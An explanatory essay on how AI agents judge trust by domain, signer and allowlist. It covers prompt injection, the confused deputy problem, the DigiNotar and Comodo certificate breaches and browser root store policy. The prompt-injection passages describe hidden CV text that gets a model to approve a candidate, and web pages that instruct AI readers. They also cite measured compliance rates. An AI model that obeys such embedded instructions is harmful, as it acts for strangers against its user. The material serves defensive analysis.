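# Delegated and transitive trust in tool-using AI agents: domains, signers and allowlists

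## Background: what a domain name, a signature and an allowlist can tell an agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser, a search engine, an email account or a sandbox for running code. A chatbot without tools works from what the user types and what it learned in training, but an agent also uses material it fetches, most of it written by strangers. Its builder therefore has to decide which sources the agent may use for information, which it may take instructions from, and where it may send data. Many products decide by domain. The maker or the customer draws up an allowlist of approved sources or destinations, and the software blocks or flags the rest. Other proposals decide by signer, judging content by whose cryptographic key signed it, regardless of where it is hosted. Both methods come from older security practice and rely on the idea that trust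 can pass from one party to another, which computer scientists were already disputing in the 1990s.

### One errand

A purchasing manager might ask an agent to open a supplier's price page, summarise what has changed and answer the supplier's last email. Quite a few parties besides the two companies would be involved.

The agent finds the page by following a link in the email, so it relies on the mail system to report who sent it. The domain name system, the internet's directory, turns the supplier's domain name into a numerical address. A certificate authority (CA), an organisation that signs certificates tying domains to cryptographic keys, vouches for the server's key, and the browser's maker chose to accept that CA. The supplier's site may then redirect the agent elsewhere. The supplier's staff wrote the prices on the page, but a customer may have written the review underneath, and an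 advertising company may have filled the box at the side. If the prices are in a PDF, the agent treats the text extracted by a conversion tool as the document itself. When the agent replies, it relies on the address being right and on whoever reads that mailbox. The reply could also reveal too much, since an agent with access to the manager's mail can see the highest price the manager would accept.

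Most of these parties are usually honest, but the agent has checked hardly any of them, and they vouch for very different things. A certificate authority, for example, does not vouch for prices.

### Prompt injection

Besides false information, the price page can contain a prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an essay by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model does so.

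This can happen because developers join their own instructions and the outside text into a single prompt. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate so that the database never executes it. A language model lacks this separation and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from everything before it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection was.

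The open web already contains many prompt injections. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and their colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive for nearly 4,000 known phrasings, then checked the matches by a partly manual procedure. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 285 hosts. Site operators had placed 80.6% of them. Another 17.6% were in material that outsiders had posted through a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in user comments.

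Checking that a page came from the domain's owner would succeed in all of these groups, but the owner wrote the injection only in the largest one. In the rest, the check would identify the wrong author. The figures call for caution, because a search for stock phrases misses unusual wording and a few templates account for most of the count. Many of the operators also seem to have wanted only to keep scrapers off their content. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. Text that an attacker tailored to a particular agent might succeed more often than these mass-produced phrases.

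### From a domain to a root store

A domain is a registered name such as example.com. Whoever registers it controls it and may let thousands of others publish under it. Browsers use a finer boundary, the origin, which combines scheme (such as https), host and port. This boundary keeps scripts from one origin away from another origin's data, but it doesn't separate two authors whose text appears on the same page.

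A digital signature uses a pair of keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. The signer uses the private key to sign a piece of content, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. The check fails if even one character of the content has changed or if a different private key made the signature. A successful check therefore links the content to a key, but it doesn't show who holds that key. Certificates exist to identify the holder.

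When a browser connects to the supplier's site, the server presents a certificate that binds the domain to a public key, and proves that it holds the matching private key. A certificate authority has signed the certificate. Often a higher authority has signed a certificate for the first, and so on up to a root. The browser checks each signature with the key from the certificate above it, along with the dates and the name. Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy (1996), in *Decentralized Trust Management*, write such a path as a list, CA₁, cert₁, CA₂, cert₂, …, CAₙ, certₙ. CAᵢ signs certᵢ for the next authority, and the last certificate belongs to the party one wants to reach. To use the list, one must already know the key of CA₁. On the web, this key comes from the root store, the set of authorities that a browser or operating system accepts by default. Nothing further up the chain backs the root store.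 If an authority in it signs a certificate for the wrong party, as happened after the breach of the Dutch authority DigiNotar in 2011, every check still succeeds.

Even a correct certificate doesn't show that a site's owner is trustworthy. To issue an extended validation certificate, the strictest common kind, a certificate authority must establish which legal entity controls the site. The CA/Browser Forum is a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers. Its *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026) state that such a certificate concerns the company's identity, not its behaviour, and disclaim any assurance that the company is actively trading, obeys the law, deals honestly or is safe to do business with. NAVER Cloud Trust Services, a certificate authority, has much the same disclaimer in its own policy.

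### Lists for reading and lists for sending

Allowlists come in two kinds, which products do not always distinguish. A list of sources limits what the agent may read. It protects against bad information and injected instructions as long as the approved pages contain only text by the people the approver had in mind. A list of destinations limits egress, the data that leaves the agent's environment. It works as long as only whoever controls an approved destination can collect the data sent there.

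A site can belong on one list and not the other. A newspaper may be fine to read, but it should not receive a customer file. A payroll company must receive salary data, but the agent should not take instructions from its help pages.

Reading and sending are hard to separate in practice, because an agent that fetches a page or an image transmits an address, which can carry data to whoever runs the server. A company that approves a domain for reading has therefore also approved it, to some extent, as a place to send data, perhaps without having thought about it. Approving a domain also covers every page on it, when the company may have had only one page in mind. This is part of why OpenAI chose not to rely on lists of trusted sites for the links its agents open.

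### Four questions

Four separate judgments hide in the phrase "trusted source":

- **Authenticity:** did this come from X?
- **Authority:** may X instruct the agent?
- **Reliability:** is X right?
- **Confidentiality:** may data go to X?

*Weaving a Web of Trust*, an early essay on web commerce, uses an example to distinguish authenticity from authority. Clara, a customer, opens an encrypted session with her bank and fills in a form to pay her rent. Encryption protects the session from outsiders, but Bob, at the bank, still has to decide whether to approve the transfer.

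An agent faces the same difficulty if the supplier's page tells AI readers to accept the new prices at once. The instruction may be authentic, but the supplier has no authority to give the manager's agent orders. AI developers have written this distinction between authenticity and authority into the documents that guide their models' training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) recognises three kinds of "principal" whose instructions count: Anthropic, the operator who builds a product on the model, and the user. Search results, documents and tool outputs are "conversational inputs", and the model should treat any instructions in them as information, including those in an email the user shares or in output from the model's own subagents. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a comparable "chain of command", which gives every instruction an authority level. According to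 the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the platform's rules come first and instructions in untrusted data come last, and the model ignores the latter by default. Both developers' documents describe how a model ought to behave. David C counts this sort of training among the measures that add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has no such distinction built in.

The other questions can also have different answers for the same source. The manager has authority over the agent but may still misremember an order number. A national statistics office may publish excellent figures, but that is no reason to send it the company's contracts. The company's lawyers may see the contracts and still be wrong about the price of steel. A table copied to an anonymous website fails the authenticity test, but every row may be correct.

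How much proof of origin an agent needs depends on what a message asks it to do. In practice, the agent often has to check authenticity first, since a claim to authority is worth little if anyone can forge it. Anthropic therefore tells its model to be suspicious of unverified messages that claim to come from Anthropic. It relaxes this rule for messages that ask for more caution, such as a request to stop swearing, because the model would honour that request even from an ordinary user.

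### Delegated trust, transitive trust

Delegated trust means relying on another party to decide or act in one's place. A person who browses the web, for example, leaves the choice of certificate authorities to the browser's maker. Transitive trust means that A trusts C because A trusts B and B trusts C. Security teaching often presents this as unavoidable. A Columbia University lecture slide titled *Transitive Trust* states that A trusts C in this case, often without knowing it, and that a web of such relations is only as secure as its weakest link.

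Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, dispute this. They object to what they call "unintensional" transitivity, in which B can add to the things A trusts without A's consent or even awareness. If trust inherently worked this way, A could never know what risks it was running. They argue that people who believe it does are confusing trust with other relations that are transitive.

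*Trusting in Computer Systems*, Harbison's 1997 Cambridge doctoral thesis, treats trust as a substitute for knowledge. People rely on trust when they lack a fact they need to complete some business. Trust therefore always involves risk, and it depends on who is trusting and what they know. Harbison was arguing against the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria, which made "trusted" a property of the system itself. He also separates honesty from competence. In his example, a boss trusts a finance officer of proven honesty but not his afternoon figures, which tend to need correcting because he drinks at lunch.

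Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, later put the distinction into rules:

- A trusts B about X: if A believes that B says X, then A believes X.
- A trusts B's honesty about X: if A believes that B says X, then A believes that B believes X.
- A trusts B's competence about X: if A believes that B believes X, then A believes X.

Honesty and competence together give trust, though Harbison's thesis uses the word for the honesty rule alone. Christianson then tries to prove that trust is transitive and shows where the proof fails. Suppose Alice trusts Bob, Bob trusts Carol, and Alice hears Carol say X. Alice reasons that Bob would believe X if he knew what Carol had said, and that X must be true because Bob is competent. This wrongly assumes that Carol would tell Bob the same thing she tells Alice. The proof would also work if Bob were a liar, which suggests that something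 is wrong with it.

An example adapted from the earlier paper with Harbison illustrates the gap. Carol keeps the backup key to Bob's online account. She faces a shutdown while Bob is offline, and must either publish the key so that Bob keeps his access or destroy it so that nobody else gains access. Bob's private policy determines which she does. Carol gives Alice a message for Bob that appears to state the key, but Bob will understand from it that Carol has destroyed the key. If Alice follows the proof, she now believes something false. Bob was right to trust Carol, and he has not told Alice anything.

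The story is contrived, and in everyday life a friend's recommendation usually carries some weight, but one counterexample is enough to invalidate a rule of inference. Christianson's more ordinary example needs no deception. Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice because Carol has always serviced his car superbly. Carol gives Bob special treatment because she is attracted to him, so Alice gets only ordinary service.

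Reliance does pass down the chain. Harbison points out that if A relies on B for something, and B relies on C for it, then A relies on C, whether or not A has agreed or knows. So the slide's critics disagree with it more about what to call the danger than about the danger itself. The choice still has practical consequences. If trust spreads by its nature, an unknown C is unavoidable, but on Christianson and Harbison's account it is a design fault, one form of which Harbison calls hidden delegation. Reliance need not be risky where A can check the result. Christianson imagines a security certificate that only Bob may issue, after tests that Carol runs. The tests are public, so Alice can repeat them without having heard of Carol.

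Certificate hierarchies have this problem. In Christianson's example, Edwina wants George's public key. Her authority does not have it, so it asks the top authority, which gets it from George's authority. To accept the key, Edwina must assume that the top authority trusts George's authority, though nobody consulted her about this. If every pair of users gets keys this way, each user has to trust every authority in the tree.

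### Trust for a stated purpose

Blaze and colleagues observe that a certificate shows who holds a key, but not whether an application should trust that key for a given purpose. Each application still has to extract a name from the certificate, look up what that name may do and decide whether to permit the request. A mistake in that decision can do as much damage as a forged identity.

Their prototype, PolicyMaker, attaches permissions directly to keys. A company might let one key sign purchase orders up to $500, and up to $5,000 if a second authorised key countersigns. The policy need not identify the keys' owners. Blaze and colleagues also let users choose whether trust is transitive, so one user can accept certificates from an authority but not from others that authority trusts, while another user accepts both. A policy can restrict what a third party may vouch for and limit how many times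 trust is passed on.

In the errand example, the supplier's allowlist entry would specify permitted purposes as well as a domain. It might allow the site to supply prices for certain goods and to receive replies about open orders, and nothing else. The difficulty is that somebody must write these purposes down in advance. PolicyMaker also evaluates whatever description of the action the application provides, and in an agent that description may come from a model that has just read the supplier's page.

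### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, and the staff had given it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records.

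Every identity and permission was genuine. The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, but no way to state which it was using for a given file. Hardy explains that checking for forbidden names would not have helped for long, because sensitive files kept appearing and some requests to write in that directory were legitimate. He favoured capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would have had to supply a token for the billing file, and had none. Hardy leaves it as an exercise to show that access lists, which record who may use what, do not solve the problem. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016) that access control and capabilities are fundamentally different mechanisms.

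A list of approved destinations is an access list in this sense. It determines whether the agent may send to a domain, regardless of whether the manager wanted the message sent or a sentence on the supplier's page prompted it.

David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Tymshare could repair its compiler, at least in principle, by making it specify whose authority it was using. A model reads the manager's request and the supplier's text as one stream, so he advises limiting the damage instead. Under one rule he quotes, from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. An agent that had read the supplier's page would then lose access to the manager's mailbox, which it may need for a sensible reply. This kind of safety makes the agent less useful, and an allowlist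 is attractive partly because it seems to avoid that tradeoff.

A valid certificate or signature helps establish authenticity. Products that approve a domain or a signer often treat that approval as establishing authority, reliability and confidentiality too. This may be defensible where one organisation writes every page on its domain and guards its keys, but much less so where strangers can post, links can redirect to other sites, or a certificate authority can issue a certificate to the wrong party. When does knowing the domain or the signer justify letting an agent believe what it reads, act on it, or send data back?

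## DigiNotar, 2011: a trusted signer issues forged certificates

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a private venture of Dutch notaries. By 2011 its certificates secured ordinary websites, let people sign documents with the legal force of a handwritten signature, and supported government services such as the vehicle and land registers. Browsers and operating systems accepted its root certificate by default, so anyone who could make DigiNotar's computers sign a certificate could pose as almost any website. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used those computers to issue forged certificates.

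Most of what is known about the breach comes from two reports by the Dutch security company Fox-IT. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) presented interim findings within a week of DigiNotar's first call for help. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), published a year later, covered the full investigation.

### From a web server to the signing keys

On 17 June 2011 the intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers, which ran outdated software with known security holes. From there the intruder moved into the office network and, by 1 July, into the protected part of the network that held the CA servers, the computers that issue certificates. The first attempts to make a certificate date from 2 July, and the first known success from 10 July.

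Staff had to pass several locked doors, a hand scanner and a PIN pad to reach the CA servers, and two people had to approve each certificate request. The private keys were kept in a hardware security module, a device that stores keys and signs with them, and an employee had to activate each key with a smartcard. But the servers were also reachable over the network, and while a key was active, the software signed requests automatically. The intruder therefore only needed to reach a machine that could use a key, without stealing the key itself. Like Hardy's compiler, the module had no way to determine on whose behalf it was acting.

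The intruder eventually controlled all eight CA servers. According to Prins, the servers belonged to one Windows domain, a group of computers under shared administration, and a single weak password gave access to all of them.

DigiNotar had a daily test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records. The test had not been working, and when it was running again on 19 July it found certificates that nobody had ordered. Staff revoked 128 that day, 129 more on 21 July and another 75 on 27 July. They also hired an outside security firm, and by the end of the month they believed the incident was over.

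Fox-IT eventually identified 531 forged certificates. They carried 53 different common names (the part of a certificate that most software reads), including names belonging to Google, Facebook, Skype, the Tor Project, the CIA and Mossad. In 187 cases the name imitated another authority's root certificate, though Prins thought these were ordinary certificates that could not sign others.

The true number of forged certificates may be higher. Investigators identified the forgeries by their conspicuous names, so they could have missed any with ordinary names. The servers kept their logs on their own disks, where the intruder had deleted or altered records, so a log with no sign of forgery did not rule it out. Several servers also held serial numbers that matched no known certificate. The software may even have been able to produce a forgery with the same serial number and dates as a genuine certificate.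 Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that nobody could rely on certificates from the affected authorities any longer, including those DigiNotar had issued properly.

### What the 300,000 addresses show

One forged certificate that DigiNotar missed in July covered every subdomain of google.com. From 4 August an attacker used it on a large scale to intercept traffic between Google and users in Iran. The attacker also had to divert users to a false site, and Fox-IT thought the attacker had probably done so by planting false entries in the domain name system.

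The estimate of the damage comes from revocation checks. A browser that receives a certificate may check whether it is still valid by sending its serial number to the issuing authority's server, which returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". DigiNotar's server logged the time, serial number and internet address of each request, so it had a record of many victims' browsers checking the forged certificate. Fox-IT counted 654,313 "good" responses to 298,140 different addresses. These responses stopped on the evening of 29 August, when DigiNotar revoked the certificate.

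DigiNotar's server answered "good" for the certificate although the company had no record of it. Under the protocol's standard, "good" means that the authority has not revoked the certificate, but it "does not necessarily mean that the certificate was ever issued" (reproduced from a mailing-list exchange in Appelbaum, 2011, *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail*). The check therefore worked as a blocklist, which couldn't include a forgery that DigiNotar didn't know about. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed its server to answer "revoked" for any serial number missing from the company's records.

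The interim report placed more than 99% of the addresses in Iran. The final report gives 95%, but applies that figure to addresses in one passage and to enquiries in another. Most of the remaining addresses that Fox-IT sampled were proxies and similar relays, which people in Iran could have been using to get around censorship. The concentration is strong evidence that the attacker was targeting users in Iran.

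The count is much weaker evidence of how many people the attack reached. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Diginotar Quantitative Analysis ("Black Tulip")* quotes the commentator Cem Paya as saying that the logs give "a very limited picture of impacted users". Fox-IT concedes much of this in its final report. A whole office or household may share one address, and one person may use several in a month. Some old browsers, such as Internet Explorer 6, never made the check, so their users don't appear in the logs. An attacker who controls the network can also block the check. These errors could make the count too high or too low, and neither Paya's remark nor the blog gives a better figure.

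The logs also don't record what happened after a browser accepted the certificate. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* treated the 300,000 addresses as some 300,000 compromised Gmail accounts, which goes beyond the evidence. Fox-IT claimed only that the attacker could have read mail and taken passwords or login cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in. The attacker could then have used a victim's mailbox to reset the victim's Facebook or Twitter password, since those services treat whoever reads the mailbox as the account's owner.

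The attack came to light because Chrome applied an extra test to Google's own sites. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google support forum that Chrome had rejected the certificate. A commenter under Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) quotes the explanation that only a very small subset of authorities could vouch for Gmail in that version of the browser. Other commenters, writing from Iran, complained that US sanctions kept them from downloading or updating Chrome. Tehran Bureau's *Internet Security Attacks on Iran Google Users Went Undetected for 2 Months* (2011) counts nearly two months of exposure, roughly the time since the intruder made the certificate. The heavy use that Fox-IT could see lasted 25 days.

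### Why a small Dutch company could vouch for Google

Google's choice of certificate authority did not protect its users from DigiNotar, because any authority that a browser trusts can, with few exceptions, sign for any domain. *Analysis of the HTTPS Certificate Ecosystem* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a certificate for google.com signed by a German university. If the university holds a trusted signing certificate, browsers treat its signature as being as valid as one from Google.

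The group scanned the public internet 110 times between June 2012 and August 2013 and found 1,832 certificates that could sign other certificates, held by 683 organisations. More than 80% of these organisations were not commercial certificate authorities, and they included libraries, museums and religious institutions. Only seven of the 1,832 certificates had a "name constraint", which limits the holder to certain domains, so that a university, for example, could sign only for its own.

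Most of these organisations were in no browser's root store. A root authority had signed an intermediate certificate for them, or for someone above them, and an intermediate usually has all the signing powers of the root. The arrangement is useful because it lets the root authority keep its most valuable key offline. But at the time nobody published a full list of intermediates, and Durumeric and colleagues could identify one only after a server had used it. A browser maker who approved a root was therefore approving parties it couldn't name, which is the spread of trust without consent that Christianson and Harbison had objected to.

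Simple arithmetic shows why the number of authorities matters. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that browsers trust 150 roots, and that each has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.14,

or about 14% a year. Over ten years it rises to about 78%. With 683 organisations at the same rate, it would be about 50% in a single year. If just one of the 150 roots is careless and has a 10% chance of failure, the yearly figure goes from 14% to about 22%, and every site on the web shares the added risk, whichever authority it pays.

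The inputs are invented, and the assumption of independence is unrealistic. Authorities run the same software, rely on the same resellers and answer to the same governments. According to a report quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Fake Certificates Reveal Flaws in the Internet's Security*, authorities fall under the jurisdiction of about 50 countries, any of which could compel one to forge certificates. DigiNotar ran dozens of separately named authorities. In *DigiNotar audit*, Frantzen (2011) counts six in the interim report that had issued forged certificates and 24 more whose security had failed, all in the same intrusion.

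Attackers also learn from one break-in and move on to the next. A script on one of DigiNotar's servers contained a phrase that investigators knew from an attack on another authority, Comodo, in March 2011. Prins took the phrase for a deliberate signature. But someone could have planted it to mislead, according to the Shostack blog, so the link is likely but not certain. A hacker who claimed both attacks also claimed to have penetrated four more authorities. One of them, GlobalSign, stopped issuing certificates while it investigated, then resumed.

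Dependence between failures could make the true figure lower or higher than 14%. Shared weaknesses cause failures to cluster. If all 150 roots always failed together, the chance of any failure in a year would be only 0.1%, but when one occurred, no certificate on the web could be trusted. Attackers who look for the weakest authority, however, make a first failure more likely than an average rate suggests. The formula captures neither effect, and it is useful mainly for showing that small risks per authority add up when any one of them can sign for every site.

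### Comodo and the borrowed check

Comodo, a larger company than DigiNotar, relied partly on resellers known as registration authorities to check applicants. On 15 March 2011 an intruder took over an account at one of these resellers, created a new user and ordered nine certificates, for names that included Google's mail service, Yahoo's login page, Skype and Mozilla's site for browser add-ons. Comodo's systems signed all nine, so the intruder needed no access to the certificate authority's own servers.

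Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) stresses that its keys and its own infrastructure were untouched. This is true, but it didn't make the certificates reliable. Comodo's signature was supposed to mean that somebody had confirmed who was asking, but in practice it meant only that the order had come from a reseller's account. In Christianson's terms, Comodo was honest, since it signed what it believed, but it wasn't competent on this point, because its belief rested on a check that the reseller hadn't made. A person visiting Yahoo was relying on the reseller's password, probably without ever having heard of the reseller.

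Comodo discovered the fraud almost immediately, revoked the certificates and told the browser makers. It knew of only one certificate that the intruder had collected, and the first test of that certificate returned "revoked". Comodo concluded from the Iranian IP addresses and the choice of targets that a state was probably behind the attack, but it called this evidence circumstantial.

Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) criticises Comodo for trusting resellers whose network security it did not oversee and for signing the certificates directly from a root. If each reseller had had its own intermediate certificate, Mozilla could have cut off a single reseller. Instead it wrote the serial numbers of the bad certificates into Firefox and asked Comodo to set up separate intermediates. Mozilla kept quiet until the repaired browser was ready on 22 March, fearing that attackers would block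 the update if they knew about it. Within days it called the delay a mistake, because users could have protected themselves sooner. When an intruder tried another reseller account on 26 March, Comodo's new controls stopped the attempt.

### Browsers, the Dutch state and bankruptcy

Unlike Comodo, DigiNotar lost its place in the root stores within days of the forum post. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons: DigiNotar had known of forged certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, although some were for Mozilla's own site; nobody could establish how many forgeries existed; and attackers were already using them. Apple, Google and Microsoft also withdrew their trust. Edge (2011) calls it unprecedented for browser makers to block every certificate from an authority rather than only the known bad ones.

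The blog Freedom to Tinker also described DigiNotar's breach as far worse than Comodo's, partly because the intruder could issue even extended validation certificates. Size may also have affected how browsers treated the two authorities. A paper quoted in Schneier on Security's *Economic Failures of HTTPS Encryption* argues that browsers cannot drop a major authority because too many sites depend on it. Comodo was both prompt and large, and DigiNotar was neither, so we can't tell from these two cases whether promptness or size mattered more.

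When Mozilla stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, it at first exempted those for Dutch government services at the government's request. The government's computer emergency team believed that these certificates came from a separate process that had not been compromised. Fox-IT then found that the intruder had also controlled the server that issued them. The government withdrew its assurance, and Mozilla ended the exemption.

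On the night of 2 September the interior minister held an emergency press conference and warned that visitors to government websites could no longer be sure they were on the right site. The next day a director acting for the state took charge of DigiNotar's operations. IEEE Spectrum, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the government told citizens to use pen and paper for official business. A ministers' letter summarised by Frantzen suggested leniency for people who missed tax deadlines as a result. The telecommunications regulator struck DigiNotar off its register on 14 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. Replacing the certificates took longer. DigiNotar's remaining qualified and government certificates stayed valid until 28 September, and the tax administration, which took extra precautions, kept using some others after November.

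van der Meulen (2013), in *DigiNotar*, calls the affair the first digital disaster in the Netherlands and attributes its scale to poor oversight, little awareness of risk and the lack of a plan for limiting the damage. The government had made one company's signature a condition of a great deal of public business, and had no quick way to do without it.

### The question the signature answered wrongly

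When a browser in Iran opened the fake Google site, every signature was valid, but DigiNotar's key had signed a certificate falsely stating that the server's key belonged to Google. Authenticity failed because of the signer, not the cryptography.

The other failures followed from it. Users had trusted Google with their mail, but their browsers sent passwords and cookies to someone else. With a stolen cookie, the attacker could then send Google requests in the user's name, and Google would wrongly treat them as authorized. Reliability might have been unaffected. If the attacker passed on the real pages, every message in the inbox was correct, and the user had no reason to suspect anything.

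Having google.com on an allowlist would not have protected an agent from the forged certificate. An allowlist checks the domain name and relies on the certificate to establish that the server belongs to that domain, so it depends on every authority in the root store. Chrome's narrower rule about which authorities could sign for Google caught the forgery in 2011. Mozilla had a similar rule for Firefox's own updates, so the false Comodo certificates could not have interfered with them. Both companies could protect their own domains this way because they controlled a browser, which most site owners did not. Certificate Transparency, a later system of public logs, makes forged certificates easier to discover.

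## How browsers decide which certificate authorities to trust

A root store is an allowlist of certificate authorities. Since Mozilla published its first policy in 2004, browser makers have had to decide in public which authorities join the list, what evidence they must provide to stay and how to remove them without breaking websites. Anyone who keeps a list of approved domains or tools for an agent faces the same decisions.

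Four companies run the stores that matter most. Firefox uses Mozilla's, Apple's devices use Apple's, and Windows and the Edge browser use Microsoft's. Chrome uses Google's on every major system except iOS, where Apple's rules prevent it. An agent depends on the store used by the software that makes its connections, so the same agent may accept a certificate on one computer and reject it on another.

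### Admission, audits and incident reports

A CA applies through a database that the root programmes share. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires that the CA's root key be no more than five years old, that an auditor attest to how the CA created and protected the key, and that the CA have already passed a full audit. Mozilla also holds a public discussion, which ran from 7 November to 23 December 2025 for a new root from the Hungarian CA Microsec. *Approval of Microsec's e-Szigno TLS Root CA 2023* (Wilson, 2026) then announced that Mozilla intended to approve the root and gave objectors seven more days. Getting into all the major root stores typically takes two to three years, according to Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*.

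Once admitted, a CA must follow the CA/Browser Forum's Baseline Requirements, which include checking that an applicant controls the domain or address in the certificate. Auditors must examine the CA at least once a year, with no gaps, from the creation of its root key until the CA destroys the key or the root leaves the store. The CA must also report every breach, however minor it seems, on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker. Anyone can read these reports and ask questions, and outsiders often find problems that the CA left out.

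Google also tells CAs not to assume that "trust is transferable". A CA must give 30 days' notice of a sale where the law allows, and Google may make the new owner apply again. A CA also needs Google's approval to bring another organisation's CA under its root. In August 2026 Google told the Japanese company SECOM that it had broken this rule. SECOM had used one of its roots to sign a certificate for another of its CAs, which extended Chrome's trust to everything beneath that CA. SECOM (2026) reported that this included CAs run by another organisation, JPRS, without Google's approval. Google's rule forbids what Christianson and Harbison had objected to, the spread of trust without consent, but it did not stop the new certificate from working.

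### What Chrome asks of each entry

To stay in Chrome's root store, a root must offer users more value than risk. Google gives no formula, but it measures value mainly by whether the CA is issuing certificates, whether websites have installed them and whether Chrome relies on them. Google's *CABF F2F 64 Chrome Browser Update* (2025) applies this test to unused roots, which issue only test certificates. An unused root protects nobody, yet whoever obtains its key can sign certificates for almost any site. Approving a domain that an agent never visits similarly adds risk without benefit.

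Google also wants each root to serve one purpose. Certificates can secure email, sign software and identify users as well as websites, and many older roots did several of these jobs. Since 15 June 2026, every CA beneath a root in Chrome's store has had to state in its own certificate that its purpose is to identify servers, though older CAs may also identify users. If Google finds a violation, Chrome stops accepting new certificates from that root 90 days later. This is a cruder version of what PolicyMaker offered, which was trust limited to a stated purpose.

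Restricting the names a CA may sign for would address the weakness that let DigiNotar vouch for Google. In its *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.6* (2025), Google reserves the right to limit a CA to certain top-level domains, such as .fr, or to certain domains beneath them, even if the CA's own certificate has no such limit. An older Mozilla proposal suggests that such limits would barely affect many CAs. Over one year, 60% of roots had issued certificates for fewer than 11 top-level domains, and 28% had never issued one for .com. The proposal cites the French government agency ANSSI, whose root could sign only for French country domains after an incident there. An intruder in a restricted CA could still forge certificates for the domains it may sign for, but not for the rest of the web.

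From 15 September 2027 Chrome will accept at most two roots per CA owner, apart from those it is already phasing out. This means a large migration for big CAs. DigiCert postponed the move to its two chosen roots from 15 October to 12 November 2026, and warned customers that they would have to change any systems that accept only particular older roots. The cap reduces the number of keys that can sign for the whole web, but not the number of organisations that hold them. DigiNotar lost control of dozens of its authorities in one intrusion, so removing one of an owner's several roots probably reduces risk less than removing a separate company.

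### Expiry dates for roots and certificates

Mozilla stops trusting a root for websites once its key is 15 years old. For email the limit is 18 years. The oldest roots are leaving in stages:

| Root key created | Mozilla ends website trust |
|---|---|
| Before 2006 | 15 April 2025 |
| 2006–2007 | 15 April 2026 |
| 2008–2009 | 15 April 2027 |
| 2010–2011 | 15 April 2028 |
| 2012 to 14 April 2014 | 15 April 2029 |
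| Later | 15 years after creation |

Mozilla sets a 15-year age limit on roots trusted for websites. It lists 14 roots that lost this trust in 2026 and 19 due to lose it in April 2027. Mozilla's main reason for the limit is that the rules keep getting stricter while existing roots keep their old exemptions. Before July 2012, for example, the Baseline Requirements did not oblige CAs to have an auditor witness the creation of a root key. The limit sends every CA back through admission under current rules, including those that have done nothing wrong. Google has the same limit. It first proposed seven years, but *Moving Forward, Together* explains that Google extended the term after hearing from CAs and studying how widely devices recognised their roots.

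Website certificates are getting much shorter lifetimes. A certificate records what a CA checked on a particular day, and the domain may later change hands. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum approved a schedule to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 200 from 15 March 2026, 100 from 15 March 2027 and 47 from 15 March 2029, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk (2025). CAs must also check more often that an applicant controls a domain. They could once reuse the same proof for more than two years, but will eventually have to renew it after ten days.

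Shorter certificate lifetimes limit the harm from a bad certificate even if nobody revokes it, but they do little against a fast attacker. The heavy use of DigiNotar's forged Google certificate lasted 25 days, which is within a 47-day limit. Shorter lifetimes also make manual renewal impractical, so from 15 March 2027 Google will require the CAs in its store to offer automatic issuance and renewal.

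### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency was a response to the DigiNotar breach. Before issuing a certificate, a CA submits a near-final copy to a public log. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp as a promise to add the entry, and the CA includes the timestamp in the finished certificate. Many browsers reject a certificate without timestamps from at least two logs, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs its own logs.

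The structure of the logs makes tampering detectable. The operator computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each entry, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until one value remains, which the operator signs. Changing or deleting any entry would change this top value, which others have already recorded. To prove that a log of *n* entries contains a particular certificate, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash for each level of this tree of hashes, about log₂ *n* in all, or about 30 for a billion certificates.

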